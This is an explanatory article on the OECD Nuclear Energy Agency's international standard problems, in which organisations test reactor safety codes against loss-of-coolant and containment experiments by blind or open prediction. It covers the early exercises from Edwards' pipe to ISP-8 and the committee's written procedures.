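# International standard problems: testing nuclear safety codes by blind prediction, and what they suggest for AI evaluation

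## What a standard problem is and why reactor safety needed one

An international standard problem (ISP) is an exercise in which organisations from many countries calculate the same reactor safety experiment with their own computer codes, then compare their answers with the measurements. In many of the exercises, analysts submit their calculations before they see the measurements. The series is sponsored by the Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations (CSNI), part of the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The committee and the first exercise both date from 1973. That exercise concerned hot water escaping from a pipe four metres long. The most recent exercise held its closing meeting in March 2026. Since 2024, government institutes in several countries have tested AI models jointly, and some of their difficulties resemble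 ones that reactor analysts met decades earlier.

### The accident behind the early exercises

Most of the early exercises dealt with loss-of-coolant accidents (LOCAs). A pressurised water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, keeps its cooling water liquid at around 300 °C by holding it at about 155 times atmospheric pressure. A LOCA begins when a break in that system lets the water out. The chain reaction stops almost at once, but radioactive decay in the fuel still produces heat at about 6 or 7% of full power just after shutdown and more than 1% an hour later. In a reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 megawatts, that means tens of megawatts must still be removed after an hour, without the normal cooling.

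After a large break, the accident has three phases: blowdown, refill and reflood. During blowdown, which lasts perhaps half a minute, the pressure collapses and the remaining water boils. The rate at which water and steam leave through the break, called the break flow, determines how fast the system empties. Steam cools the fuel rods far less well than water does, so heat stored in the fuel spreads into the cladding, the thin zirconium-alloy tube around it. Once the pressure has fallen far enough, tanks of cold water under compressed gas, called accumulators, discharge into the system without pumps. During refill, this water fills the bottom of the reactor vessel up to the lower end of the rods, which are surrounded by steam and keep heating up. During reflood, the water rises into the core, but the rods are at first too hot to wet. The boundary between wet and dry metal, called the quench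 front, moves slowly up the rods over some minutes while steam and droplets cool the part above it.

Small breaks develop more slowly and can leave the system at high pressure for a long time. They got much more attention after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. *International Standard Problems and Small Break Loss-of-Coolant Accident (SBLOCA)* (Aksan, 2008) describes this change of direction and five exercises on small breaks.

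Regulators watch the temperature of the cladding because too little cooling damages it. Above roughly 1,000 °C, the zirconium in the cladding reacts quickly with steam. The reaction gives off hydrogen and more heat and leaves the metal brittle, so the rods may shatter when cold water reaches them. United States rules cap the peak cladding temperature at 2,200 °F, about 1,200 °C. They also limit how much of the cladding may oxidise, and ANT International's *Loss of Coolant Accident, LOCA* (2025) lists 17% among the historical criteria. Nearly everything earlier in the accident affects the cladding temperature, so it summarises a calculation well but is a poor guide to what went wrong in one, because errors can cancel. In ISP-9, for instance, the participants' calculated pressures agreed reasonably well with the measurement although their break flows differed a good deal.

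### Why analysts calculate the accident

Nobody can stage this accident in a power station. It would wreck the plant, and one test would cover only one break size, in one place, at one power level, while a safety case has to cover many. Regulators also have to decide whether to approve a plant before it runs. The argument that the emergency cooling will work therefore rests on calculation, so it matters how far that calculation can be trusted.

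A system code is a computer program that calculates flow, pressure and temperature throughout the cooling system during an accident. Licensing calculations long used deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The ISPs use best-estimate codes, which aim to predict what would really happen, because a pessimistic code is meant to err on the safe side, so an error in that direction would not reveal a fault in it.

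The pipe in ISP-1 shows how such a code works. Analysts know it as Edwards' pipe. It was 4.07 metres long and 72.8 millimetres across, full of water at 7 megapascals (about seventy atmospheres) and 240 °C, with a glass disc closing one end. When the disc broke, the pressure fell and the water flashed into steam. To calculate this, an analyst first cuts the pipe into volumes, say twenty in a row, each some 20 centimetres long and holding a little under a litre. Neighbouring volumes meet at junctions. This division is the nodalization. For each volume the code keeps an account of mass and energy, and for each junction it works out the flow. In simplified form:

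V · dρ/dt = W_in − W_out

V · d(ρu)/dt = W_in · h_in − W_out · h_out + Q

(L/A) · dW/dt = p_up − p_down − Δp_friction

V is the size of the volume, ρ the density of the fluid, u its internal energy per kilogram, W the mass flow, h the energy that each kilogram carries across a junction, and Q the heat from the wall. L and A are the length and cross-section of the flow path, and p is pressure. The code uses density and internal energy to look up pressure and temperature in tables of the properties of water and steam. It then uses the pressures to calculate the next set of flows, moves forward a fraction of a millisecond, and repeats the process.

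The laws of conservation of mass and energy are not in dispute, but the analyst has to add models that are less certain. The flow at the broken end has a maximum that depends on the state of the fluid, however low the pressure outside, and the code needs a separate model to calculate it. Analysts often multiply that model's result by a discharge factor. In ISP-6, which concerned steam and water escaping from a tall vessel, agreement with the measurement depended on choosing that factor well. Friction, boiling and heat transfer are also calculated with formulas fitted to earlier experiments, which may not resemble the case being analyzed.

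The nodalization also affects the result. In a real reactor, emergency water reaches the core through the downcomer, a ring-shaped gap inside the vessel wall. If the analyst models the whole ring as one volume, the code averages the falling water with the rising steam. Splitting the ring into sectors allows water to fall on one side while steam rises on the other, and in ISP-5 this improved the calculated passage of emergency water down the ring. A model of a full plant involves hundreds of such choices. They are all recorded in the input deck, the file that describes the facility, the nodalization, the code options, and the initial and boundary conditions (the starting state, and the flows, powers and pressures imposed from outside). Two analysts with the same code can write different decks and get different answers, a problem the committee later studied as the "user effect".

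### Small rigs and a large plant

Two kinds of experiment supply the measurements. A separate effects test isolates one process or component. Examples are Edwards' pipe and the single heated tube at Grenoble in which the French Atomic Energy Commission studied reflood for ISP-7. An integral test uses a scaled model of a whole cooling system or of the containment building around it. Up to ISP-11, every integral test of a cooling system came from one of three facilities. Semiscale in Idaho and PKL in Germany used electrically heated rods instead of nuclear fuel. LOFT (Loss of Fluid Test), also in Idaho, eventually had a working nuclear core of about 50 megawatts.

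Scaling means shrinking the plant without changing the course of the accident. If power and water volume shrink by the same factor, each litre of water receives as much heat as in the plant, and events happen at the same speed. The area of the break has to shrink by that factor too, so that the model empties as quickly as the plant would. By volume, Semiscale was 1/2000 the size of a commercial plant, PKL 1/134 and LOFT 1/50. These factors are approximate. *LOFT/L3-, Loss of Fluid Test, 7. NRC L3 Small Break LOCA Experiment* (1992), the record of the LOFT small-break tests, gives the guiding ratio as a 50-megawatt core to a 3,000-megawatt one, or 1/60, and adds that the designers departed from it for some components.

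Height also matters, because gravity drives both refill and the natural circulation that cools a core once the pumps have stopped. PKL therefore kept its fuel rod simulators at full length. NEA (2025) describes the facility as a copy of a four-loop plant of 1,300 megawatts electrical, scaled to preserve these effects of height. Keeping the full height while reducing the volume to 1/134 makes the model tall and thin. A vertical pipe is nearly twelve times narrower than in the plant, and each litre of water touches nearly twelve times as much wall. The metal therefore stores and loses more heat, relative to the amount of water, than it does in the plant. A German model containment had a similar distortion, with about 2.4 units of inner surface for each unit of volume, against about 0.9 in commercial containments.

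No rig therefore shows directly how the plant would behave. The experiment checks the code, and the code then calculates the plant's behaviour. This is sensible, but a code can do well at 1/50 scale and still be wrong at full size. Experimenters have tried to reduce this risk by repeating a test at a different scale. ISP-8 used a Semiscale experiment designed as a counterpart to a LOFT one, so the same sequence took place in two models whose volumes differed by a factor of forty. That helps, although both are still far smaller than a power station. Separate effects tests carry a different risk. In ISP-7, the formulas in one widely used American code came from bundles of rods cooled on the outside, and they did not fit a tube cooled on the inside. The exercise's results were judged unrepresentative of how well codes predict plant behaviour.

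### What the answers are judged against

These findings come largely from the engineering professor Helmut Karwat, who compiled the NEA's *CSNI International Standard Problems (ISP)* (2000), a summary of every exercise up to ISP-43. He defines an ISP as a comparison of calculations with one another "and above all" with a carefully specified experiment. The NEA's current definition requires only that codes be compared with each other "or" with an experiment, but the exercises of the 2020s still end by comparing the calculations with measured data.

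An ISP can be blind or open. In a blind exercise the organisers withhold the results until the participants have submitted their calculations. In an open one the participants have the results from the start. The committee has had written rules for these exercises since 1977, most recently revised in NEA (2004). Many exercises now have a blind phase followed by an open one. In the blind phase of ISP-53, on the reflooding of heated rod bundles, the organisers supplied the geometry and boundary conditions but not the outcome. According to NEA's *Progress in the ASNR COAL reflooding experiments* (2025), the participants presented their blind calculations to one another at a meeting in June 2025. The French safety authority showed them the measurements only at the end of that meeting, and an open phase followed.

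The order matters because an analyst who knows the answer can change a discharge factor or redraw a few volumes until the curve fits, and the fit is then weak evidence of how well the code will predict the next accident. Open exercises are better for finding out why a calculation missed, but they can still be difficult. In the committee's first containment problem, in 1979, the participants had the measurements, yet Karwat reports that their results were about as far off as those of an earlier blind exercise in a national programme.

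Karwat distinguishes the ISP from two other kinds of international comparison by the independent result used to judge the submissions. In an ISP, this is the measured data. In a computational benchmark, participants solve the same equations by different numerical methods, and the reference would be the exact mathematical solution. Usually there is none, so they face what Karwat calls the "often insurmountable difficulty" of deciding who is nearest to reality. A round robin test compares methods of inspecting metal for hidden flaws. Teams examine the same samples, some with defects that the organisers put there deliberately, as in the PISC trials of reactor steel. The organisers then cut the samples open to check the teams' findings.

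The name of an exercise does not show which kind it is. Karwat noted that people outside the committee sometimes call ISP-like exercises benchmarks. The NEA now does so too, and its *WGAMA ISP-53* labels the phases of that exercise "open benchmark" and "blind benchmark".

The distinction matters because codes can agree with each other and still be wrong. They share ancestors, textbooks and fitted formulas, so they can also share mistakes. In ISP-8, most of the predictions showed the hot rods becoming wet again too early. Without the experiment, a reader might well have taken the majority view for the right one.

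Measurements also contain errors. Edwards' pipe was a very simple experiment, but the readings of the initial temperature along the pipe were unreliable, and a code that starts from the wrong temperature will mispredict the pressure even if its equations are right. An ISP needs an experiment whose errors are small compared with the differences between the codes, and the organisers did not always have one.

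### How many exercises there have been

Published totals differ and count different things. Karwat's foreword gives forty-seven exercises in more than twenty-five years, but his list contains forty-six: forty-two numbered between ISP-1 and ISP-43 (ISP-32 was cancelled), three containment problems labelled CASP 1 to 3, and one test of a shear wall's resistance to earthquakes. His table of the countries that proposed the experiments also adds up to forty-six, including twelve from Germany and ten from the United States. The total is forty-seven only if it includes ISP-32.

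Aksan counts forty-eight standard problems, but that is probably the serial number the series had reached rather than a tally. NEA's *International Standard Problem No. 48* (2005) records that the committee approved ISP-48, on a quarter-scale model of a concrete containment, in June 2002. Karwat's method, which includes the unnumbered exercises and leaves out the cancelled one, would give fifty-one up to ISP-48.

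The series has since reached ISP-53, and NEA's *March 2026 ASNR lab visit* (2026) mentions its final meeting. Counted the same way, that makes fifty-six exercises between 1973 and 2026, assuming none of the numbers after 43 dropped out as ISP-32 did. A stricter count might also exclude ISP-1 and ISP-2, because only American institutions took part in them. The total leaves out the International Atomic Energy Agency's separate series of "international collaborative standard problems", one of which IAEA (2022) describes.

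Karwat's forty-six exercises include eighteen integral tests of cooling systems, sixteen separate effects tests, ten containment tests, one test that combined cooling system and containment, and the seismic wall exercise. Aksan puts 80% of the exercises under coolant system behaviour. Karwat's categories give a share close to that only if every separate effects test is counted as a test of coolant system behaviour, but several of them concerned molten core material on concrete or the transport of radioactive particles.

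## 1973–1979: the first exercises, on pipes and small test loops

Nine of the fifty-six exercises ended before 1980: ISP-1 to ISP-8 and the first containment problem, CASP 1. The details below come from Karwat's summary for the NEA, which does not state whether ISP-2 and ISP-3 were blind.

| Exercise | Ran | Experiment | Institutions (countries) | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISP-1 | Jan–Oct 1973 | Edwards' pipe | 6 (1) | Measurements public by 1970 |
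| ISP-2 | Sept 1973–Jan 1975 | Semiscale 1011 | 5 (1) | Not stated |
| ISP-3 | 1975–76 | Heated vertical pipe | 14 (14) | Not stated |
| ISP-4 | Nov 1975–Mar 1978 | Semiscale S-02-6, small break | 9 (9) | Blind |
| ISP-5 | May 1977–Apr 1978 | LOFT L1-4, large break, no nuclear core | 8 (8) | Blind |
| ISP-6 | Dec 1976–Aug 1978 | Tall vessel, Frankfurt | 12 (10) | Open |
| ISP-7 | 1978–June 1979 | Reflood of one tube, Grenoble | 9 (8), then 4 (3) | Blind, then open |
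| ISP-8 | Feb 1978–June 1979 | Semiscale S-06-3, large break | 9 (8) | Blind |
| CASP 1 | May 1978–Sept 1979 | Steam-line break in a model containment | 12 (11) | Open |

### Edwards' pipe and thermal equilibrium

Most codes of the 1970s rested on an assumption called thermal equilibrium. Under it, the water and steam in each volume always have the same temperature, which is the boiling temperature at the local pressure. Boiling begins the instant the pressure falls to the saturation pressure, the pressure at which water of that temperature boils. After that, energy alone fixes x, the fraction of the mass that is steam:

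x = (h − h_f) / (h_g − h_f)

Here h is the energy per kilogram of the mixture, and h_f and h_g are the values for boiling water and steam at the current pressure. The formula has no time term, so the calculated steam forms instantly.

The water in Edwards' pipe had a nominal temperature of 240 °C, at which the saturation pressure is about 3.3 megapascals (MPa). Water at that temperature holds about 1,038 kilojoules per kilogram. At 2.5 MPa, boiling water holds 962 and steam 2,802, so if the pressure fell that far, x, the steam's share of the mass, would be about 4%. Steam is so much bulkier than water that this 4% would fill nearly three quarters of the volume. The water near the closed end cannot expand that much in a few milliseconds. In an equilibrium calculation, the pressure therefore stops falling near 3.3 MPa and then declines only as the pipe empties.

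The real pressure behaved differently. When the glass disc broke, a wave of falling pressure ran from the open end towards the closed end. Sound travels through hot water at roughly 760 to 1,520 metres per second, so the wave crossed the four metres in three to five milliseconds. *Loss-of-Coolant Analysis* (Fabic, 1969), a report for the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, plots pressures from a British test in what is evidently the same pipe, at the same starting pressure. Eight centimetres from the closed end, the pressure dropped clearly below the saturation pressure and then recovered. Gauges 1.5 metres from the closed end and 33 centimetres from the open end showed no significant dip.

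The usual explanation is that boiling takes time, because bubbles have to form and heat has to flow to their surfaces from the surrounding water before they can grow. Meanwhile the water stays liquid at a pressure where it should be boiling, a state called superheated or metastable. As the bubbles grow, they push the pressure back up towards saturation. Edwards had calculated this process with an assumed delay and an assumed number of starting points for bubbles, and had found pressure dips all along the pipe. Most measurements showed dips only near the closed end, so Fabic looked for another cause.

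He proposed that the closed end cools the water next to it, and cooler water boils at a lower pressure. To test this, he modelled a shorter American pipe filled with water at 254 °C. He got no dip with a uniform temperature, but one appeared when he set the water at the closed end to 166 °C, with the temperature rising over the next few centimetres. When the cold zone was longer than about 13 centimetres, the dip became an oscillation. Nobody had measured the temperatures in those tests, so he had to guess the profiles. In a different American pipe, though, thermocouples had measured steep gradients near the closed end and large differences between the top and bottom layers of water.

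The case is weaker for Edwards' pipe itself. Tomlinson and Aumiller (1999), in *An Assessment of RELAP5-3D Using the Edwards-O'Brien Blowdown Problem*, reproduce initial temperatures from a letter that the United States Atomic Energy Commission sent in January 1973, as ISP-1 began. The water was at 231 °C eight centimetres from the closed end and 234 °C at the next gauge, a difference that lowers the saturation pressure by only about 0.15 MPa. The coldest reading, 224 °C, came from near the open end. There could still have been a colder pocket right at the end wall, beyond the last thermocouple, and Karwat calls these readings unreliable. Fabic's own code was not purely an equilibrium code either. It raised the speed of sound in mixtures containing little steam, which he acknowledged brings in some non-equilibrium indirectly.

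The one finding Karwat gives for ISP-1 is that non-equilibrium is significant in fast depressurisation, and later work mostly supports it. *Some limitations on the use of the assumption of thermal equilibrium* (1977), from the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, compared equilibrium and non-equilibrium models with two simple experiments. The early transient, when there was almost no steam, generally needed a non-equilibrium model. Over longer times equilibrium predicted the pressure well enough, although friction in the steam-water mixture seemed too low. *Arbitrary-rate relaxation techniques for the numerical modeling of compressible two-phase flows* (2021) reproduced the dip in pressure in a similar pipe test at 290 °C, using a model in which boiling happens at a finite rate. *On the attainable metastability of liquids during depressurisation* describes how the dip varies with the liquid's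 temperature across many experiments, including Edwards's. The pressure falls about as far as nucleation theory allows in liquids near their critical point, but hardly below saturation in much cooler ones.

In a reactor, an equilibrium code can therefore predict the slow emptying of the system correctly but get the first milliseconds wrong, when pressure waves put their largest loads on the structures inside the vessel. It can also be wrong at the break, because the water there has had very little time to boil.

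### How a code calculates break flow

Break flow has a maximum because pressure changes outside can no longer travel upstream once the fluid at the opening moves at its local speed of sound. The flow is then "critical" or "choked". For a steam-water mixture the simplest calculation is:

G = ρ · a

W = C · A · G

G is the critical flow per unit area, ρ the density, a the speed of sound, A the area of the break and C the discharge factor.

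The difficulty is the speed of sound, *a*. Fabic's report gives it as hundreds of metres per second or more in water and about 490 in steam, but only about 30 in water with a trace of steam, if the steam and water stay in equilibrium. At 30 metres per second, the flow from Edwards' pipe would be about 24,000 kilograms per second per square metre. Glass fragments left around the rim blocked about 13% of the opening, so the total flow would be roughly 90 kilograms per second, from a pipe that held about 14 kilograms of water. The flow then drops as the mixture becomes less dense.

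If boiling lags behind equilibrium, the speed of sound at the opening is higher and more water escapes. Fabic's code used a correction that R. E. Henry had fitted to measurements. When the steam fraction by mass, x, is below 5%, the correction divides the equilibrium flow by √(20x). It changes nothing at 5% steam and multiplies the flow by 2.2 at 1%. When only liquid reached the opening, the code used a different fitted formula. Analysts who kept the plain equilibrium model could adjust the discharge factor to make up the difference, but they needed a measurement to set it.

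The ISP-1 experimenters never measured the break flow directly. This mattered when Tomlinson and Aumiller recalculated the test with RELAP5-3D, a much later American code. The model supplied with the code had twenty equal volumes, a uniform temperature of 229 °C and a pipe area 6.7% too small. They corrected the area, rearranged the volumes around the gauges and put in the test's uneven temperatures. The calculated pressures changed little, but the amount of steam near the break changed markedly and the break flow became erratic. A further run with the new volumes and a uniform temperature showed that the uneven temperatures alone had caused this. A different critical flow model gave a higher flow at the start and was much less sensitive to the temperatures. Neither model matched the measured steam content much better than the other, so Tomlinson and Aumiller could not say which break flow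 was right.

As in ISP-9, a good match on pressure was weak evidence that a code had the break flow right. The British experimenters had seen part of this problem and added X-ray beams through the pipe, because local pressures gave too little information to judge a model (*Some non-equilibrium effects in depressurization experiments on water-filled systems*, 1978). One beam measures density only along a single line, so they used five in a later, wider pipe.

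Analysts have also used different starting temperatures for the same test. Karwat lists 240 °C, Fabic used an average of 237 °C, and the old RELAP5-3D model used 229 °C, as does *Modeling of the Edwards pipe experiment*. Boiling should begin at 3.3 MPa for the highest of these temperatures and at about 2.75 MPa for the lowest. RELAP5-3D's standard tests still included Edwards' pipe in 2012, now with a non-uniform temperature (Bayless, *RELAP5-3D Developmental Assessment*, 2012).

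### ISP-3: fourteen countries and no common conclusion

A similar confusion over starting conditions spoiled the whole of ISP-3. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited organised the exercise, which used a rig named after its Italian owner, CISE. The test section was a vertical tube 4 metres long and 21 millimetres wide, heated at a constant 109 kilowatts, with about 10 metres of unheated pipe at each end. The water started at 9.9 MPa and escaped while the heating continued, so the codes had to model boiling caused by the falling pressure and by the hot wall at the same time.

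Fourteen institutions, each from a different country, submitted calculations. Most used RELAP-4, the American system code that dominated these years, or one of three others called DANAIDES, RAMA and NAIAD. They compared the pressures at both ends of the section, the temperatures of the wall and the fluid, and the amount of water left. The results differed widely, which Karwat attributes to different discharge models, different nodalizations and confusion about the correct initial conditions.

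Any one of these would have been a useful finding, but together they made the exercise nearly impossible to interpret, because nobody could tell which difference in the input had produced which difference in the answer. Nobody could work this out from the measurements either, because the test section had too few instruments and the starting state was uncertain. According to Karwat, the participants were "unable to arrive at common conclusions".

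They recommended rerunning the problem, finding out how strongly the answers depended on the fitted formulas, and then having everyone use one agreed set of formulas. Any remaining difference would come from the numerical methods, which they could check against an agreed "benchmark solution". This was a sensible way to separate the causes, although the benchmark could not show whether the formulas were right. No later exercise in Karwat's list repeats the CISE problem. The committee's written rules date from the year after the report on ISP-3.

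### Break flow and accumulators in Semiscale and LOFT

By then, ISP-2 had tested the codes on a small loop instead of a pipe. In its experiment, Semiscale test 1011, all the water started at the same temperature, and the designers had scaled little beyond the ratio of water volume to break area, so the test could check a code but did not represent a plant. The findings mostly concerned another simplification of the time, the assumption that steam and water mix evenly.

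ISP-4 used a rebuilt Semiscale with forty electrically heated rods, four of them hotter than the rest, and a total power of 1.56 megawatts. (Its report is titled "International Standard Problem 8", presumably by mistake.) The participants made blind predictions of a small break, and generally overestimated the break flow and the accumulator flow and underestimated the pressure in the upper part of the vessel. These errors are consistent with each other, because a calculated system that loses water too quickly also loses pressure too quickly, and its accumulators then deliver too much water. With the wrong amount of emergency water in the loop, the calculated rod temperatures are unlikely to be right, and for the hot rods they differed significantly from the measurements.

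In ISP-8, which covered a large break, the predicted break flow and accumulator flow were again higher than measured, but the predicted pressures generally agreed well with the measurements. Too high a break flow should have made the predicted pressures too low, so two errors may have cancelled, or the measured flow may have been too low. The second is plausible because, as Karwat notes, the experimenters had not calibrated the flow meter at the break nozzle for mixtures of steam and water. The evidence that the codes overpredicted break flow is therefore stronger for ISP-4 than for ISP-8.

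The calculated rod temperatures in ISP-8 depended on when the rods dried out, which the codes predicted imprecisely. Most codes also overpredicted temperatures in the upper part of the core. In the calculations, an upward flow through the core rewetted the rods and cooled them sooner than in the experiment.

The problem with the flow measurements is clearest in ISP-5. The test used the LOFT facility before the facility had a nuclear core, with plates to imitate the core's resistance to flow. It simulated a "200%" break, in which a main pipe breaks completely and water escapes from both ends. LOFT initially held 7.71 cubic metres of water at 279 °C. Over the whole test, the measured break flow added up to about 1.39 times the initial amount of water, so the analysts multiplied all the flow measurements by 1/1.39, or 0.72.

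Without that check, a code that predicted the break flow exactly would have appeared to be 28% too low, and an analyst who calibrated a discharge factor against the raw data would have built the measurement error into the code. The correction is crude because a single factor makes the total plausible but cannot account for an instrument error that changes as the steam content rises throughout a blowdown. The exercise's recommendations included error analyses of both the experiment and the predictions.

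ISP-5 also showed that equilibrium codes needed calibrated critical flow models to predict the break flow accurately, and that the accumulator models were inadequate. Another difficulty arose where the cold emergency water met steam. If a code forces both to one temperature at once, the steam in that volume condenses immediately, and the calculated conditions can jump back and forth across the boiling line. Calculations made after the test with non-equilibrium codes did not have these oscillations. The people who ran them already knew the test result, but the oscillations come from the equilibrium model's structure, so a better discharge factor would not remove them.

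### The same code in different hands

ISP-6 was the first of these exercises in which the differences between analysts were a notable finding in themselves. The German reactor safety organisation GRS chose a test from the Battelle Institute in Frankfurt that simulated a steam-line break in a boiling water reactor by letting steam and water escape from a vessel 11.9 metres tall. The vessel was about two thirds full at 7.11 MPa. When the pressure falls, bubbles form throughout the water and its surface rises. If the mixture reaches the outlet, the flow changes from steam to a much heavier mixture of steam and water, so a code must calculate the rising level well to predict the loss of water.

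Twelve institutions took part, and all had the measurements. Some used equilibrium codes such as RELAP-4, and others used newer non-equilibrium codes. Users of the same code still got different results, which Karwat takes as a sign of "the importance of code user effects". The analyst's choice of discharge factor mattered most once a mixture of steam and water was leaving the vessel. The analyst also chooses the time step size and the nodalization, and the exercise led to a recommendation to study how these interact.

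The test was poorly suited to comparing the two kinds of code. Measured water temperatures ranged from 285.5 to 289.5 °C, on both sides of the boiling point of about 287 °C at 7.11 MPa. A non-equilibrium code should predict whether water in a given part of the vessel boils immediately or only after the pressure drops further, but the analysts did not know the water's starting state well enough to check this.

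ISP-8 gave further evidence of the user effect, this time from a blind exercise. Brookhaven National Laboratory's final report, *Comparative analysis of the International Standard Problem 8 calculations*, grouped the results by stage of the accident and by which of the five codes was used, and noted how the results depended on the user.

### Formulas outside their range: ISP-7

The Grenoble tube tested reflood, where codes rely heavily on fitted formulas for heat transfer. The French experimenters heated a single tube evenly with 6.2 kilowatts and sent water up through it at about five centimetres a second. A vacuum chamber with a reflecting shield kept heat losses low, and the pressure stayed at 0.3 MPa. The participants predicted the wall temperature at four heights and when each height would cool down. They also predicted the steam temperature and the amount of water carried out at the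 top.

With steady conditions and a simple shape, this looked like an easier case than a reactor core. But RELAP-4/MOD6 used formulas for bundles, which did not fit a tube because water in a bundle can move sideways between channels. The water was also strongly out of equilibrium, with steam forming at the wall while most of the liquid was still below its boiling point. Codes that assumed equilibrium could not predict all of the measurements.

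The judgement that ISP-7 was unrepresentative is fair, since a reactor core consists of rod bundles, not tubes heated from outside. But that judgement also limits what a good result on a bundle can prove, because a code's output looks the same whether or not its formulas suit the case.

### The first containment problem

CASP 1 applied the same kind of comparison to the containment building. When a pipe breaks in one room, the pressure there rises before the steam can spread, and it briefly pushes hard on the walls between that room and its neighbours. The peak pressure in the whole building matters later, followed by how fast the steam condenses on cold concrete.

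The Battelle Institute had a concrete model containment of 626 cubic metres, about a hundredth the volume of a commercial one, and supplied it with steam from the high-pressure rig of ISP-6. For this test it linked six compartments in a chain. The participants calculated pressure differences between rooms up to 2.5 seconds, pressures and temperatures in each room up to 50 seconds, and overall conditions up to 1,500 seconds. The short-term results depended on the resistance of the openings between rooms and the amount of water that the steam carried through them, both of which the analyst had to estimate, and also on nodalization. Heat transfer to the walls mattered more later.

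These open calculations did no better than an earlier blind exercise, more likely because of uncertainty in the steam supply than because seeing the answer does not help. The organisers gave everyone the rate at which steam entered the building as an input, and this rate had fairly large error bands. Adjusting a nodalization cannot correct an error in the steam supply, except by adding a second error that hides it. The exercise's recommendation was to run further containment problems with better instruments, to avoid "premature conclusions about code capabilities".

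## How an exercise is run: the written rules from 1977 to 2004

Confusion over starting conditions spoiled ISP-3, and written rules can prevent that kind of trouble. The committee published its first set in 1977 as CSNI Report No. 17. The series had covered only loss-of-coolant accidents (LOCAs) until then, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists the report as "CSNI LOCA standard problems". A third revision followed in November 1989 and a fourth in March 2004, published as the agency's *CSNI International Standard Problem Procecures* (2004; the misspelling is on the title page). Before writing the fourth, the committee's working group on accident analysis ran a survey with eleven sets of questions about how to improve the exercises. J.-C. Micaelli of IRSN, the French institute for radiation protection and nuclear safety, led the revision.

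Revision 4 gives an ISP seven objectives:

1. to understand postulated and actual accidents better;
2. to compare how well best-estimate codes predict controlled experiments and real plant events, and so improve confidence in the codes;
3. to expose deficiencies in the codes;
4. to help users judge the limits of their simulations, and so improve their skill;
5. to provide information for quantifying the uncertainty of the codes;
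6. to suggest experiments that would clear up technical ambiguities;
7. to evaluate how efficient and practicable the codes are, as well as how accurate.

The second objective is based on the assumption that comparison will raise confidence, but an exercise that achieves the third may well lower it. Either result helps a regulator, who needs to know how far to trust a code. To meet the fourth objective, training people, an exercise has to admit inexperienced analysts, and their mistakes increase the spread (how far the submitted calculations differ from one another). A wide spread therefore does not necessarily mean the codes are poor.

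### From proposal to approval

A lead country proposes an experiment and names a host organisation to run the exercise. The working group's secretariat must receive the written proposal in time to circulate it to member countries at least 30 days before the group's next meeting. The proposal describes the purpose, the main physical phenomena, the facility and the test conditions. For a blind exercise, it also states how long the lead country will keep the data locked up. If the exercise uses an event at a real power station instead of an experiment, the proposal must include what the operators did, when, and how uncertain those details are.

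The proposal must also give the instruments' type, location, number, expected accuracy and response time. Response time mattered in Edwards' pipe, where, according to Karwat's summary for the NEA, the temperature sensors took 15 milliseconds to respond, too long to follow the first pressure wave. A working group given the same information about the ISP-3 rig would have had a fair chance of noticing the rig's shortcomings before anyone began to calculate.

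The working group selects exercises by their relevance to the objectives and to its own priorities, and by whether suitable codes exist. It can choose an integral test, a separate effects test or a plant event. Where possible, the committee also encourages an evaluation of code uncertainty and a follow-up calculation of a full-size reactor or a larger experiment. The follow-up calculation partly addresses the problem of scale.

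After selection, the host fills in a standard activity proposal sheet. The Programme Review Group, which checks the quality of the committee's programme, gives its advice. The committee then endorses the exercise, asks for changes or turns it down.

The committee recommends a blind exercise "where possible", but the lead country decides whether it can withhold the data. Sometimes it can't, as with Edwards' pipe, whose measurements were already public.

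### The specification and the first workshop

Within four to six months of the committee's endorsement, the host sends every participant a specification. It includes engineering drawings with the dimensions and materials of each part of the facility, and the host should make "no assumptions on what is important". This is partly to be fair to analysts who want to model something the host thought trivial. In a blind exercise, if the host already knows the result, drawings that showed only the details that turned out to matter would also give away part of the answer.

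When an owner will not release full drawings, the host can supply the sensitive data as an input deck. This protects the owner but makes the analyses somewhat less independent, because analysts who start from the same deck share its simplifications.

For a blind exercise, the host first gives the analysts the planned initial and boundary conditions and may send the measured ones later. The analysts can use the planned values to build a model and get it working. When the measured values arrive, they change a few numbers and run the final calculation. An experiment seldom starts exactly as planned, so if they used only the planned values, the comparison with the experiment would mix the code's errors with the rig's departure from its plan.

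Telling analysts the measured starting state reveals little about what happened next, but conditions measured during the test can reveal more, so disclosing them takes more care. An accumulator, for example, discharges faster as the pressure in the cooling system falls, so the measured accumulator flow also tells an analyst something about the measured pressure. Revision 4 lets the host decide which conditions to disclose, depending on the experiment and its objectives.

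The specification also lists the quantities to calculate, where and when to calculate them, and the format for the results. The host has to explain any request for a quantity that nobody measured, and should describe the measurements, because a thermocouple measures the temperature at one point, while a code calculates the average for a whole volume.

Analysts should use the code's default options and any user guidelines, or explain why they did not. A code may offer several models for the same process, and its developers have usually tested some combinations much more thoroughly than others. If everyone departs from the defaults without saying so, a good result may only show that one team found a lucky combination. Written reasons let the host trace differences in the answers back to particular choices. Analysts may still drop a default that plainly does not suit the experiment, such as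 the rod-bundle formulas in ISP-7.

The committee also recommends that each team do at least one calculation, even if only as a sensitivity study, the way it would for a reactor. Otherwise a team might model a small rig in far finer detail than would be practical for a plant, and the exercise would test a kind of model that no safety case contains.

Within two months of the specification, the host holds a workshop of one and a half to two days to go through it and answer questions. After that, the host answers questions in writing and copies every reply to all participants, so that everyone has the same information. Revision 4 strongly recommends inviting the developers of widely used codes. They can find out early if the exercise needs a special feature, explain the current state of their codes to less experienced users, and see where the codes need improving. The organisers of earlier exercises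 on the same subject should also come to pass on what they learned about the science and running an exercise.

### Submission, comparison and later analysis

Participants have six months from the first workshop to submit. Each report must identify the code and its version, describe any undocumented changes to it, and explain the nodalization, the options chosen and how the time step was controlled. It must also give both the specified initial and boundary conditions and those the analyst used. The two should match, and a mismatch shows the host an input error that might otherwise be mistaken for a fault in the code. Best-estimate codes are preferable, though Revision 4 also allows the tools that institutions use for safety studies.

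The host then has six months to write a preliminary comparison report, which plots all the calculations against the measurements and their error bands. The report should compare results across the whole group, between codes with a similar level of modelling, and between calculations made with the same version of one code.

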